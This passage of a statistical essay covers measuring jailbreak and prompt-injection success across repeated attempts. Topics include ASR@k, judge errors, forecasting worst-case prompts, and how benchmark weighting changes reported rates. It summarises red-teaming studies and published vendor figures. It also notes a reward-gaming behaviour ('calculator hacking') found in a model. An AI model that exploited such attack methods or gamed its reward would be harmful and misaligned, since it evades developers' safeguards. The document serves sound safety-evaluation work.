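At ten attempts, the mean rate greatly overestimates the share of prompts broken, and the typical-prompt rate greatly underestimates it. By 100 attempts, both overestimate it, because most prompts at or above the middle of the distribution have already broken and the 31% that remain are much harder to break than the typical prompt.

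### Ten tries at one request, or one try at ten

The second row of the table is correct for a different case, in which an attacker sends ten different requests, each drawn at random, and needs only one of them to work. Every response comes from a new prompt, so the responses are independent and each is harmful with probability m. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − m)^10, or 50%, regardless of the spread of the p_i.

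An attacker who sends the same request ten times succeeds 30% of the time on average. An attacker with ten different requests does better because a failure on one gives no information about the next, while ten failures on the same request suggest that it is a hard one.

A developer can use the mean rate alone to estimate the chance that at least one of a thousand unrelated requests causes harm, but not to estimate how often a persistent user gets the particular response they want.

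### Estimating ASR@k from repeated responses

An evaluator with n responses per prompt could estimate each p_i by the observed share c_i/n and put that into the formula. The result is too low on average, for the same reason that spreading out the p_i lowers ASR@k: sampling noise spreads out the estimates. A better estimate asks how often k responses, picked at random from the n, would include at least one of the c_i harmful ones:

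1 − C(n − c_i, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. Zhang and colleagues use this formula, which is unbiased when attempts are independent. In the table of five prompts that opened this discussion, the counts were 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4 harmful responses out of four. For k = 2 the formula gives 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, an average of 50%. The true value is 49%, and the observed shares give 47.5%. The formula works only when k is no larger than n.

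Measuring the rate over repeated attempts also requires that the attempts differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one arm of their experiment had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature zero, so the 100 responses were nearly identical. Because this problem can't be detected from any single response, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each prompt and dividing by the number of attempts. After the problem was fixed, that share was at least 0.97 in their main tests.

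Some attempts are only partly independent. If an attack produces altered versions of a request and the evaluator samples several responses to each version, responses to the same version form a cluster within the prompt. An attack will usually succeed on fewer prompts with a hundred responses to one version than with one response to each of a hundred versions, so evaluators who report "100 attempts" need to describe what they resampled each time.

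### Unequal numbers of attempts

ASR@k rises with k, so a comparison between attacks is of little use unless each had the same number of attempts. In the running example, the attack multiplies every prompt's odds of success by 2.72. With one response per prompt, the attack succeeds on 13% of prompts. Without the attack, at least one of ten responses succeeds on 30% of prompts. An evaluator who compared those figures would conclude that the attack is less effective than no attack. With ten responses per prompt in both cases, the success rate is 46% with the attack and 30% without it.

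Huang and colleagues' comparison of 392 responses against one, mentioned earlier, had this flaw. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that with 392 attempts, even a prompt with a p_i of only 1% has a 98% chance of producing at least one jailbreak. They suggest also giving the rival method 392 attempts, drawn from the 500 versions of each prompt it produced during its search.

In the temperature experiment mentioned earlier, the best-of-49 rate for Llama 2 13B Chat climbed while its single-response rate barely moved. The smaller 7B model's single-response rate rose noticeably. An invented example shows how the best-of-49 rate can climb while the single-response rate stays the same. At a low temperature, 20% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do. At a higher temperature, the same 20% each succeed 90% of the time, and the other 80% each succeed 2.5% of the time. The mean success rate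 is 20% at both temperatures, but ASR@49 rises from 20% to 77%.

A fair baseline for an attack with k attempts is therefore the plain request sent k times. Chouldechova and colleagues ran this baseline on 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. Fifty plain attempts per request at temperature 2.0 jailbroke Llama 2 7B Chat on 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best method reached 88% and most stayed below 60%, with about 50 attempts each. Its plain-request baseline was 31%, but from only one attempt. The two studies used different judges, though, and there is reason to think 83% is too high.

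Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. The classifier that Chouldechova and colleagues had used classified 80% of the requests as jailbroken, while an informal manual check found about 42%. A language model applying a published scoring rubric gave 50%, and a search for refusal phrases gave 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text as jailbroken.

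Even the lower figures are striking, because all three judges had found no successes with a single response per request. But finding no harmful responses in one try at each of 50 requests is compatible with half of the requests succeeding within 100 tries. ASR@100 can reach 50% with a mean rate as low as 0.7%, and at that rate an evaluator who samples one response to each of 50 requests should expect 0.35 harmful ones.

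Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number of attempts. On the model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one based on a fictional scenario, but the rewriting attack had used up to 25 responses per request and the fictional scenario only one. When both could use at most five, the fictional scenario's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain all of the reversal. If all requests had been equally easy, going from one response to five would have raised the fictional scenario's rate from 32% to 85%, so the lower figure of 66% suggests that some requests were harder than others.

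### How judge errors accumulate

Suppose a judge wrongly labels a harmless response as harmful with probability f. If its errors are independent, a prompt that never produces harm still counts as broken after k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of f = 1%, where 50 attempts produce a false success on 39.5% of such prompts. With 392 attempts, the share would be 98%.

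Real successes complicate this only slightly. If the judge catches every harmful response, an attempt escapes the label "harmful" only when the response is harmless and the judge is right, which has probability (1 − p_i)(1 − f). The share of prompts that appear unbroken is then the true share multiplied by (1 − f)^k. For the running example with f = 1%:

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
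| True ASR@k | 6.8% | 30% | 69% |
| ASR@k according to the judge | 7.7% | 37% | 88% |

An error of one percentage point has grown to about 20 points. Missing harmful responses matters much less. A judge that misses a fifth of them has about the same effect as making a fifth fewer attempts, which changes little when ASR@k is already flattening out.

Assuming that false positives are independent probably overstates how many prompts are falsely counted as broken. Judges tend to be wrong about particular kinds of request, and errors that recur on the same prompts add fewer false successes than errors spread across all prompts. Real harm that recurs on the same prompts likewise adds fewer real successes. If the 1% false positive rate comes entirely from a tenth of the prompts, at most a tenth can be falsely counted as broken, however many attempts are made.

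Judges' real error rates can be well above 1%. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), two automated judges labeled the same responses from small open models. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. A blind human audit of 500 responses found harm in only 14% of those Granite flagged, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. Granite would then be wrongly flagging about 3.8% of all responses. At that rate, if each prompt were tried 100 times independently, 98% of safe prompts would be wrongly counted as broken. The audit also found harm in 3% of the responses that both judges had passed (95% interval 1% to 9%). Since nearly all responses fall into that group, HarmBench may be missing several times as much harm as it catches.

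Judge errors can distort comparisons between models even with one attempt per prompt. The expected single-response rate is s·m + f·(1 − m), where m is the true share of harmful responses, s is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give harmful responses half of the time, with a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 on one model but s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Because the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both models, detecting the problem requires checking s and f separately for each. For ASR@k, f also needs to be known very precisely.

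### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Sending every prompt a thousand times takes a lot of compute, and the counting formula above cannot estimate the rate for more attempts than the number of responses collected for each prompt. To extrapolate, an analyst needs a distribution for the p_i.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a beta distribution for p, a prompt's probability of producing a harmful response on each try. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, as in most of the paper's data, the density rises sharply as p approaches zero. The number of harmful responses in n tries follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the analyst estimates a and b from the counts by maximum likelihood.

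The law for ASR@k follows from what a failure reveals. Suppose that a randomly drawn prompt has already failed j times. By Bayes' rule, its p_i now follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b + j, so the next attempt succeeds with probability a/(a + b + j) and fails with probability (b + j)/(a + b + j). Multiplying the failure probabilities for j = 0 up to k − 1 gives the share of prompts that survive k attempts:

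1 − ASR@k = Γ(a + b)Γ(b + k)/[Γ(b)Γ(a + b + k)],

where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers. For large k this is approximately

1 − ASR@k ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · k^(−a).

The unbroken share falls as a power of k, and a alone sets the speed. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the mean rate is 9%, and ASR@k is 41% at ten attempts, 74% at 100 and 89% at 1,000. Each tenfold increase eventually multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−0.4), or 0.4. (A larger a means faster growth. One passage in the paper has this backwards, although its formulas are right.)

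Attacks can change rank as the number of attempts grows because their exponents differ. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the attack ADV-LLM beats random changes to the text on a single attempt, but the random changes overtake it by the fifteenth. The published rates at 200 and 1,000 attempts imply exponents of about 0.18 for ADV-LLM and 0.51 for the random changes.

To test their forecasts, Feng and colleagues took 159 requests from the HarmBench set, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They fitted a on 100 attempts per request and extended the observed ASR@100 with the power law:

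1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@100) · (100/N)^a.

Because the forecast starts from the observed ASR@100, it does not need b, and it partly corrects for a beta distribution that fits badly. The alternative was to put each request's observed share into 1 − (1 − p)^1000. These are the results with the HarmBench classifier as judge:

| Attack and target | Actual ASR@1,000 | Observed shares in the formula | Beta forecast |
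| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random changes, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Over all twelve combinations, the mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points for the beta forecast and 12.04 for the observed shares. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the beta forecast, but the errors in its table average 1.66. The observed shares have a larger error because using them means assuming that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Under the beta distribution with a = 0.4 and b = 4, such a request has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 900 attempts.

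The method can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a target rate. In three cases where jailbreaks had succeeded on 95% of requests after 484, 320 and 223 attempts, the forecasts based on 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197. Using 80 requests instead of 159 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

### The hardest prompts

Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low. The worst, for random changes against GPT-4.1-mini with the other judge, was 82.5%, while the true figure was 88.6%. The number of low forecasts might be due to chance, since the twelve combinations share the same requests, but a beta distribution that put too many prompts very close to zero would also make forecasts too low.

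After many attempts, only the hardest prompts are still unbroken, so ASR@k at large k depends almost entirely on the lower tail of the distribution. The running example shows how much this can matter. A beta distribution with the same mean and the same intraclass correlation (a = 0.20, b = 2.76) gives similar results at first and very different ones later:

| Distribution of p_i | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
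| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal shifts on the logit scale | 6.8% | 30% | 69% | 93% |
| Beta | 6.8% | 28% | 53% | 70% |

With only a few responses per prompt, an evaluator could not tell these apart. Feng and colleagues avoid errors this large in their forecasts because they fit the beta distribution to 100 attempts and extrapolate to only ten times as many.

Biroli argues for a tail of the first kind. In Biroli's model, an attempt must get past a barrier that varies from prompt to prompt, which makes the p_i approximately log-normal (log p_i is approximately normally distributed). For hard prompts this is nearly the same as the random-intercept model of the earlier sections, because the logit and the logarithm are nearly equal when p_i is small. The unbroken share then has no fixed exponent and falls slowly at first and faster as k grows, so a power law fitted to the early attempts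 underestimates how many prompts later attempts will break.

Biroli fitted both distributions to data on 400 requests, using up to 100 altered versions of each, and compared their forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 attempts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the log-normal forecast of the share of requests left unbroken was off by a factor of about 1.2, and the beta forecast by a factor of about 1.9. On the 3B model, the factors were 1.2 and 1.7. The log-normal forecast was also more accurate with other judges and on requests left out of the fit.

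The gain is often tiny in percentage points. On the 3B model, the two forecasts were equally good up to about 300 attempts, and by then fewer than one request in a thousand should have remained unbroken. The difference matters for estimating how many attempts it takes to break the last few requests, but much less for reporting ASR@1,000. The tests also cover only small open models, and most of them add noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an ordinary user cannot do.

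Some prompts may never succeed, for instance because a filter blocks them every time, but both distributions imply that every prompt eventually does. Feng and colleagues describe a zero-inflated extension, in which a share π of prompts has p_i = 0 and the rest follow a beta distribution. ASR@k then levels off at 1 − π instead of 100%.

No finite number of attempts can distinguish a p_i of zero from a very small one. If all n attempts at a prompt fail, its p_i could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Under the stricter labels in Biroli's data, all attempts failed for as many as 43 of the 400 requests. The analysis treats these requests as unbroken so far, but other analysts could reasonably call them unbreakable. The two readings give the same ASR@k up to the largest k tested, but different values beyond it.

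On a finite benchmark, once only one prompt is left unbroken, the unbroken share falls exponentially, as (1 − p_i)^k for that prompt, which is much faster than any power law. Biroli suggests that this explains an exponential phase that other researchers had reported at large k. A sudden drop near the end of the curve may therefore reflect the size of the benchmark and nothing about the model.

### Published figures at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

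Developers have begun to publish rates at several numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The statistics are the same as for jailbreaks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan gave these results for Anthropic's model:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
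| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| If every target had the same p_i | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Beta distribution fitted to the first two figures | 4.7% | 33.6% | 85% |
| 37% of targets never break, the rest have p_i = 7.5% | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

The last three rows are computed. At ten attempts, the assumption of equal probabilities looks nearly right, and an analyst with only the first two figures would conclude that targets hardly differ. At 100 attempts, that assumption is off by 36 points and the beta distribution by 22. A two-parameter mixture in which over a third of targets never break fits all three figures almost exactly. Three figures cannot prove that these unbreakable targets exist, and the calculation assumes independent attempts. Later attempts would also succeed less often than the early ones suggest if attackers tried their best ideas first. Still,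 the figures are a good reason not to extrapolate from ten attempts to a hundred with a single beta distribution.

Rates for the later Claude Opus 4.6 vary more between settings than between numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports from the model's system card that when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded. If every target were equally easy to attack, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give a nearly 100% chance of at least one success within 30 attempts, so here too a large group of targets must be far harder than the average.

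Multi-attempt figures can count different things. In tests of its browser agent, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported a success rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. That rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments broken at least once. It is therefore more comparable to the 4.7% in the table above than to the 63.0%, although the two tests differ in nearly everything else. Many developers publish no multi-attempt rate. A comparison by VentureBeat lists single-attempt rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o1 but no rate at 100 attempts for either.

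### The worst prompt among many

ASR@k at large k depends on the prompts that are hardest to break. A developer about to release a model may be more worried about the easiest ones. If an evaluation covers a thousand prompts and users will send a hundred thousand, at least one of the users' prompts will probably be easier to break than any in the test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how much worse. They write Q(n) for the value of p_i that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest p_i to expect among n prompts. To forecast Q(n) for an n larger than the test set, they proceed as follows:

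1. Estimate p_i for every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each to a score, ψ_i = −log(−log p_i), which increases with p_i.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1/n.
5. Convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For a wide class of distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold is nearly linear in the threshold. On the original scale, −log Q(n) therefore shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

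For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a p_i of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have a p_i of at least 0.001. The corresponding values of −log p_i are 9.21 and 6.91, so each tenfold reduction in the top fraction multiplies −log p_i by 0.75. Two more reductions give 5.18 and 3.89, so the worst prompt among 100,000 should have a p_i of about e^(−3.89), or 2%. An evaluator who took one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would most likely have seen no harm.

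Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 substances. Sampling enough responses to measure such small probabilities was impractical, so for most tests they calculated the chance that the model produces one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p_i among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. Forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the scores, instead of a line fitted to the top ten, were too low in 72% of cases, because most of the scores were far from the tail.

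A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the chance of one exact sentence understates the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that was closer to a normal jailbreak evaluation, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword that indicates useful instructions. The forecasts of the worst p_i were off by 0.17 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed one half.

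Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts causes harm when each gets a single response. Because the prompts are fresh random draws, the true mean rate is enough to calculate this chance. But when harm is rare, much of the true mean can come from prompts so unusual that a test of 1,000 contains none of them, and the observed mean is then too low. Extending the upper tail estimates the missing part. With 1,000 test prompts and up to 500,000 in use, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the fitted normal distribution.

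All of these forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adjust their requests after each refusal would violate this assumption, because their later prompts would come from a more dangerous distribution than their earlier ones. The forecasts also rest on ten data points, so replacing a few test prompts can change them considerably.

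## Which prompts, attacks and models should the average cover?

Two evaluators can test the same model with the same judge, agree on every p_i, and still report harm rates of 2% and 40%. Both rates can be correct, because a marginal rate depends on the population of prompts, attacks and models it averages over.

### The probabilistic threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to define that population before they test anything. They call the definition a probabilistic threat model, and it has three components:

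- The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful. It stands for an ideal expert's verdict, which the judge only approximates.
- The goal distribution states which harmful requests matter and how common each one is. In theory, a benchmark's prompts are a sample from it.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources and information, such as whether the attacker can develop the attack on the target model or only on a different one.

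The success criterion and the conditions together determine each p_i. The goal distribution determines the weight w_i of each request, so that

rate = Σ_i w_i p_i, where the weights add up to 1.

An evaluator who takes a plain average over a benchmark has therefore chosen a goal distribution, often without stating it.

The prompts may also be a poor sample of the intended goals. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "political activities" requests from a published set of 160 harmful prompts. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one request, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless. The study that introduced the prompts had reported a success rate above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That rate may be an accurate average over the ten requests, but it doesn't measure how often the models violated the policy.

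### Four populations, four rates

Each of the five invented prompts from the start of this discussion now represents a type of request. Model A has the harm probabilities given there (0.006, 0.036, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95). Model B, also invented, has 0.02, 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70.

| Population | Weights on types 1 to 5 (%) | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark with equal numbers of each type | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 40% | 29% |
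| Traffic, mostly type 1 | 90, 8, 1.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Benchmark prompts that broke model A on one earlier try | 0.3, 1.8, 12.6, 37.7, 47.7 | 77% | 55% |
| Attacker who knows the weakest type | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 95% | 70% |

Model B is safer than model A on the benchmark and against the attacker, but in traffic it gives 1.7 times as many harmful responses. The choice of population can therefore change which model ranks as safer, as well as the rate measured for each.

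Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the wording of two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from the dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a word-based measure of similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. A benchmark of attacks should differ from ordinary traffic, so this gap is not necessarily a defect. Kaur could find no large public collection of real attacks, so it is unknown whether the two benchmarks resemble them. Without some assumption connecting a benchmark to real use, even a run with no harmful responses puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use.

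### Prompts chosen because they worked before

Developers often build tests from prompts that earlier models handled poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such set and warns that error rates on it do not represent average traffic. Automated attackers instructed to break past GPT models produced a separate set of jailbreak prompts. The older models refuse these prompts less often, which OpenAI says is to be expected.

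This kind of selection biases comparisons between models as well as rates. In the running example, the mean rate is 6.8% and the intraclass correlation is 0.25, so prompts that drew a harmful response once will do so again 30% of the time (0.068 + 0.25 × 0.932). A new model with the same mean rate but entirely different weak prompts would give harmful responses to the selected prompts 6.8% of the time. It would appear more than four times as safe as the old model, although the two are equally safe on the full set. Real models share many weak prompts, which makes the bias smaller.

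OpenAI produced half of its jailbreak prompts with an attacker that had not generated any training data. That guards against Astra having learned to refuse one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove this selection effect, because the prompts still targeted earlier models. A fairer comparison would use new prompts chosen without regard to any model's responses, or prompts selected against each model separately.

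### Sampling from traffic

A developer can estimate the rate of bad responses in ordinary use by sampling from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that point, and had an unreleased model write the next response. The share of bad responses is a direct estimate of the traffic-weighted rate.

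They compared this method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts, which is little better than chance. But the simulation was no more accurate than simply forecasting that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many rates barely changed.

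The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so using slightly old conversations caused comparatively little error.

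The sample excluded business accounts, the API and conversations with attachments. Outside evaluators, who cannot see private conversations, can use the public dataset WildChat instead. Predictions based on WildChat were weaker but still informative.

### Counting prompts or counting responses

If prompt i has n_i responses, the evaluator can count every prompt equally or every response equally. The two rates differ by

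Σ n_i p_i / Σ n_i − mean of p_i = Cov(n_i, p_i) / mean of n_i.

The two averages agree when the number of responses is unrelated to how easily a prompt breaks. When they are related, biostatisticians call this informative cluster size. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, describe pregnant mice exposed to a toxin. The most susceptible mothers lose more foetuses and have more pups with birth defects, so the small litters have the highest defect rates. An average over pups describes "all members", while an average over litters describes "a typical member of a typical cluster".

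The same distinction applies to treatment effects. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The participant-average effect is 1.4 and the cluster-average effect is 3. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a reanalysis of the TRIGGER trial in which the two averages differed by more than 10% for some outcomes.

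Families of near-duplicate prompts are a common cause of informative cluster size in safety benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark contains 560 prompts, all paraphrases of 20 requests, with one response to each prompt. It includes 100 versions of each of the four requests that seemed most promising to its designers, and 10 versions of each of the other 16. An attack triples the odds of a harmful response in every family.

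| | Without attack | With attack | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 families of 10 prompts | 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 points | 3.0 |
| 4 families of 100 prompts | 40% | 66.7% | 26.7 points | 3.0 |
| Every prompt counts equally | 30% | 51.5% | 21.5 points | 2.5 |
| Every family counts equally | 12% | 24.2% | 12.2 points | 2.3 |

The rate without the attack is 30% or 12%, depending only on how the evaluator counts. Kahan and colleagues explain that the two risk differences are equal unless the risk difference within clusters varies with cluster size, as it does here. They also explain that the two marginal odds ratios can differ even when every cluster has the same odds ratio, if large and small clusters have different baseline rates.

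The analyst can count families equally by weighting each response by one over the size of its family. *Marginal Analyses of Clustered Data When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Williamson, Datta and Satten, 2003) applies these weights within GEE. In large samples, this is equivalent to picking one response at random from each family, analysing those responses, and averaging the results over many repetitions.

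GEE with an exchangeable correlation estimates neither average. With a correlation of 0.3 within families, it would estimate the rate without the attack as 13%. Seaman and colleagues advise against any working correlation other than independence when cluster size is informative. Mixed models have a similar problem with rates, although their review reports little bias in the slopes when only the intercept is random. Medical researchers seldom check whether cluster size is informative. In the review *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, 37 of 73 trials used one of these two methods for their main analysis, and only one of the 37 added an analysis that allows for informative cluster size.

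Which average to use depends on why the cluster sizes differ. If some prompts have more responses because users send them more often, weighting every response equally gives the rate that users experience. If some requests in a benchmark have more variants only because they were easier to paraphrase, the sizes have no meaning outside the benchmark, and weighting families equally is the better default. Williams and colleagues sample messages uniformly, so a person who sends 200 messages counts 200 times as much as a person who sends one. This is right for estimating total harm but not the risk to an average user.

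Published counts don't always let readers calculate the rate they want. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2% of prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Kaur points out that the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, can't be calculated from the card. If each of the four prompts had between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

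The bias from early stopping is harder to correct. Suppose an evaluator tries each of the five invented prompts up to four times but stops at the first harmful response. In a large set of such prompts, where the true mean is 40%, only 22% of the collected responses would be harmful, because the prompts most likely to produce harmful responses contribute the fewest responses. Weighting each prompt equally overcorrects and gives 47%, because a prompt whose first response is harmful scores 100%. Weighting by cluster size cannot remove the bias because the number of responses depends on their labels. An evaluator can get an unbiased estimate by using only the first response to each prompt.

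Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting the attack after each refusal, has run one trial.

### Thirty-six settings of one attack

The 36-setting attack that Maple and colleagues ran on Mistral-7B encodes each request, and its settings combine six values of one parameter with six of another. Its mean rate, best rate and union (the share of requests broken under at least one setting) apply to different attackers:

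| Number | Attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Mean, 15.9% | Picks one of the 36 settings at random |
| Best, 81% | Knows the best setting in advance and uses only that |
| Union, 100% | Tries all 36 settings on every request and can recognise a success |

The mean depends heavily on which settings the researchers put in the grid. One parameter sets how many letters the encoding leaves unchanged. At its highest value, 26, there is effectively no encoding. The six settings with this value average 65.7%, and the other 30 average 6.0%. If Maple and colleagues had tested only the two highest values of this parameter, the mean would have been 40%. Adding more low values instead would have lowered the mean.

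Maple and colleagues also propose a "variant sensitivity measure", the gap between the best rate and the mean, divided by the best rate. It is 0.80 for the full grid and would be 0.50 for the two highest values alone, so it depends on the grid too. They rightly ask for the mean "under an explicit variant distribution", but their own means weight every tested setting equally. Weights based on how often real attackers use each setting might be better, if anyone has that information. Otherwise, publishing the rate for every setting, as Maple and colleagues do, lets readers apply their own weights.

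They consider the objection that only the best rate matters, since a competent attacker will use the best setting. They reply that different settings may break different requests, so the best rate understates what an attacker could reach by combining them. The evidence for this is weaker than the combined success rate suggests, because trying more settings also means making more attempts. When they tested the attack PAIR on the same model with one round of conversation, three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%. If each template's successes were unrelated to the others', the expected combined rate would be 49%. Running a single template three times could produce nearly the same rate if the requests were about equally easy to break. To show that the templates complement each other, an evaluator would need to compare them with an equal number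 of runs of the best one.

### Are models a population?

The mean success rate across the three small open models in the encoding test is 8.6%. It is unclear what this average is useful for, because no user faces a model drawn at random from these three.

An average over models makes sense when the weights measure something real. For example, a regulator estimating total harm could weight each model's rate by its share of use. The regulator wouldn't need a theory of how the models were sampled, because the list includes every model of interest.

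In a regression, the analyst then treats the models as fixed effects, with a separate coefficient for each. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixed effects for models and random effects for questions. This fits because comparisons usually aim to learn about particular models across questions that could easily have been different.

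The argument for random effects goes back to Herbert Clark's 1973 critique of experiments on language. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies this critique to claims about GPT-4. Two experimenters each pick some nouns and some verbs and time people's responses to them. One finds that people respond significantly more slowly to nouns, and the other finds the opposite. Both results may be correct for the words used, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general, because neither analysis accounted for variation among words. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who claims that an attack works on "language models" needs to account for variation among models.

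Models are an awkward sample for this purpose because evaluators choose them, often for fame or availability, and many are closely related. Suppose a study tests seven versions of one model, each with a harm rate of 40%, and three unrelated models, each with a rate of 5%. The average over models is about 30%, but the average over the four families is about 14%. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) includes a random effect for each model family so that versions of the same model do not count as independent observations. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) also lets the effect of model size vary by family. Both studies test capabilities, but shared training data and methods cause the same problem in safety tests.

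A random effect can also be useful without any claim about a wider population. *DEPART* (2026) covers seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, giving hundreds of combinations. Its regression uses random effects for these combinations because separate fixed effects would be unstable, whereas random effects pull poorly measured estimates towards zero.

Small panels of models limit how much an analyst can learn this way. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, tried to let its effects vary by model, but the fits were singular, which usually means that the data are too limited to estimate so many variance terms. The published regression therefore lets the baseline differ between models but assumes that the effects are the same in all of them. A safety evaluation with that assumption would not establish whether an attack works on a model that wasn't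 tested.

Fixed effects for models are better for most safety evaluations. A random effect treats the next model as another draw from the same distribution, but developers train new models to resist known attacks. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers like those it uses for testing. A random effect is more defensible for summarising an attack across many existing model families, if the evaluator states how they selected the models.

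### Moving an effect to another benchmark

Because an attack's marginal odds ratio usually shrinks as prompts vary more, it does not carry over between benchmarks whose prompts differ in spread. For an attack that multiplies every prompt's odds of a harmful response by 2.72, the bridge distribution, with its shrinkage factor φ, gives these values:

| Standard deviation of prompts' shifts | φ | Marginal odds ratio |
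| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.51 |

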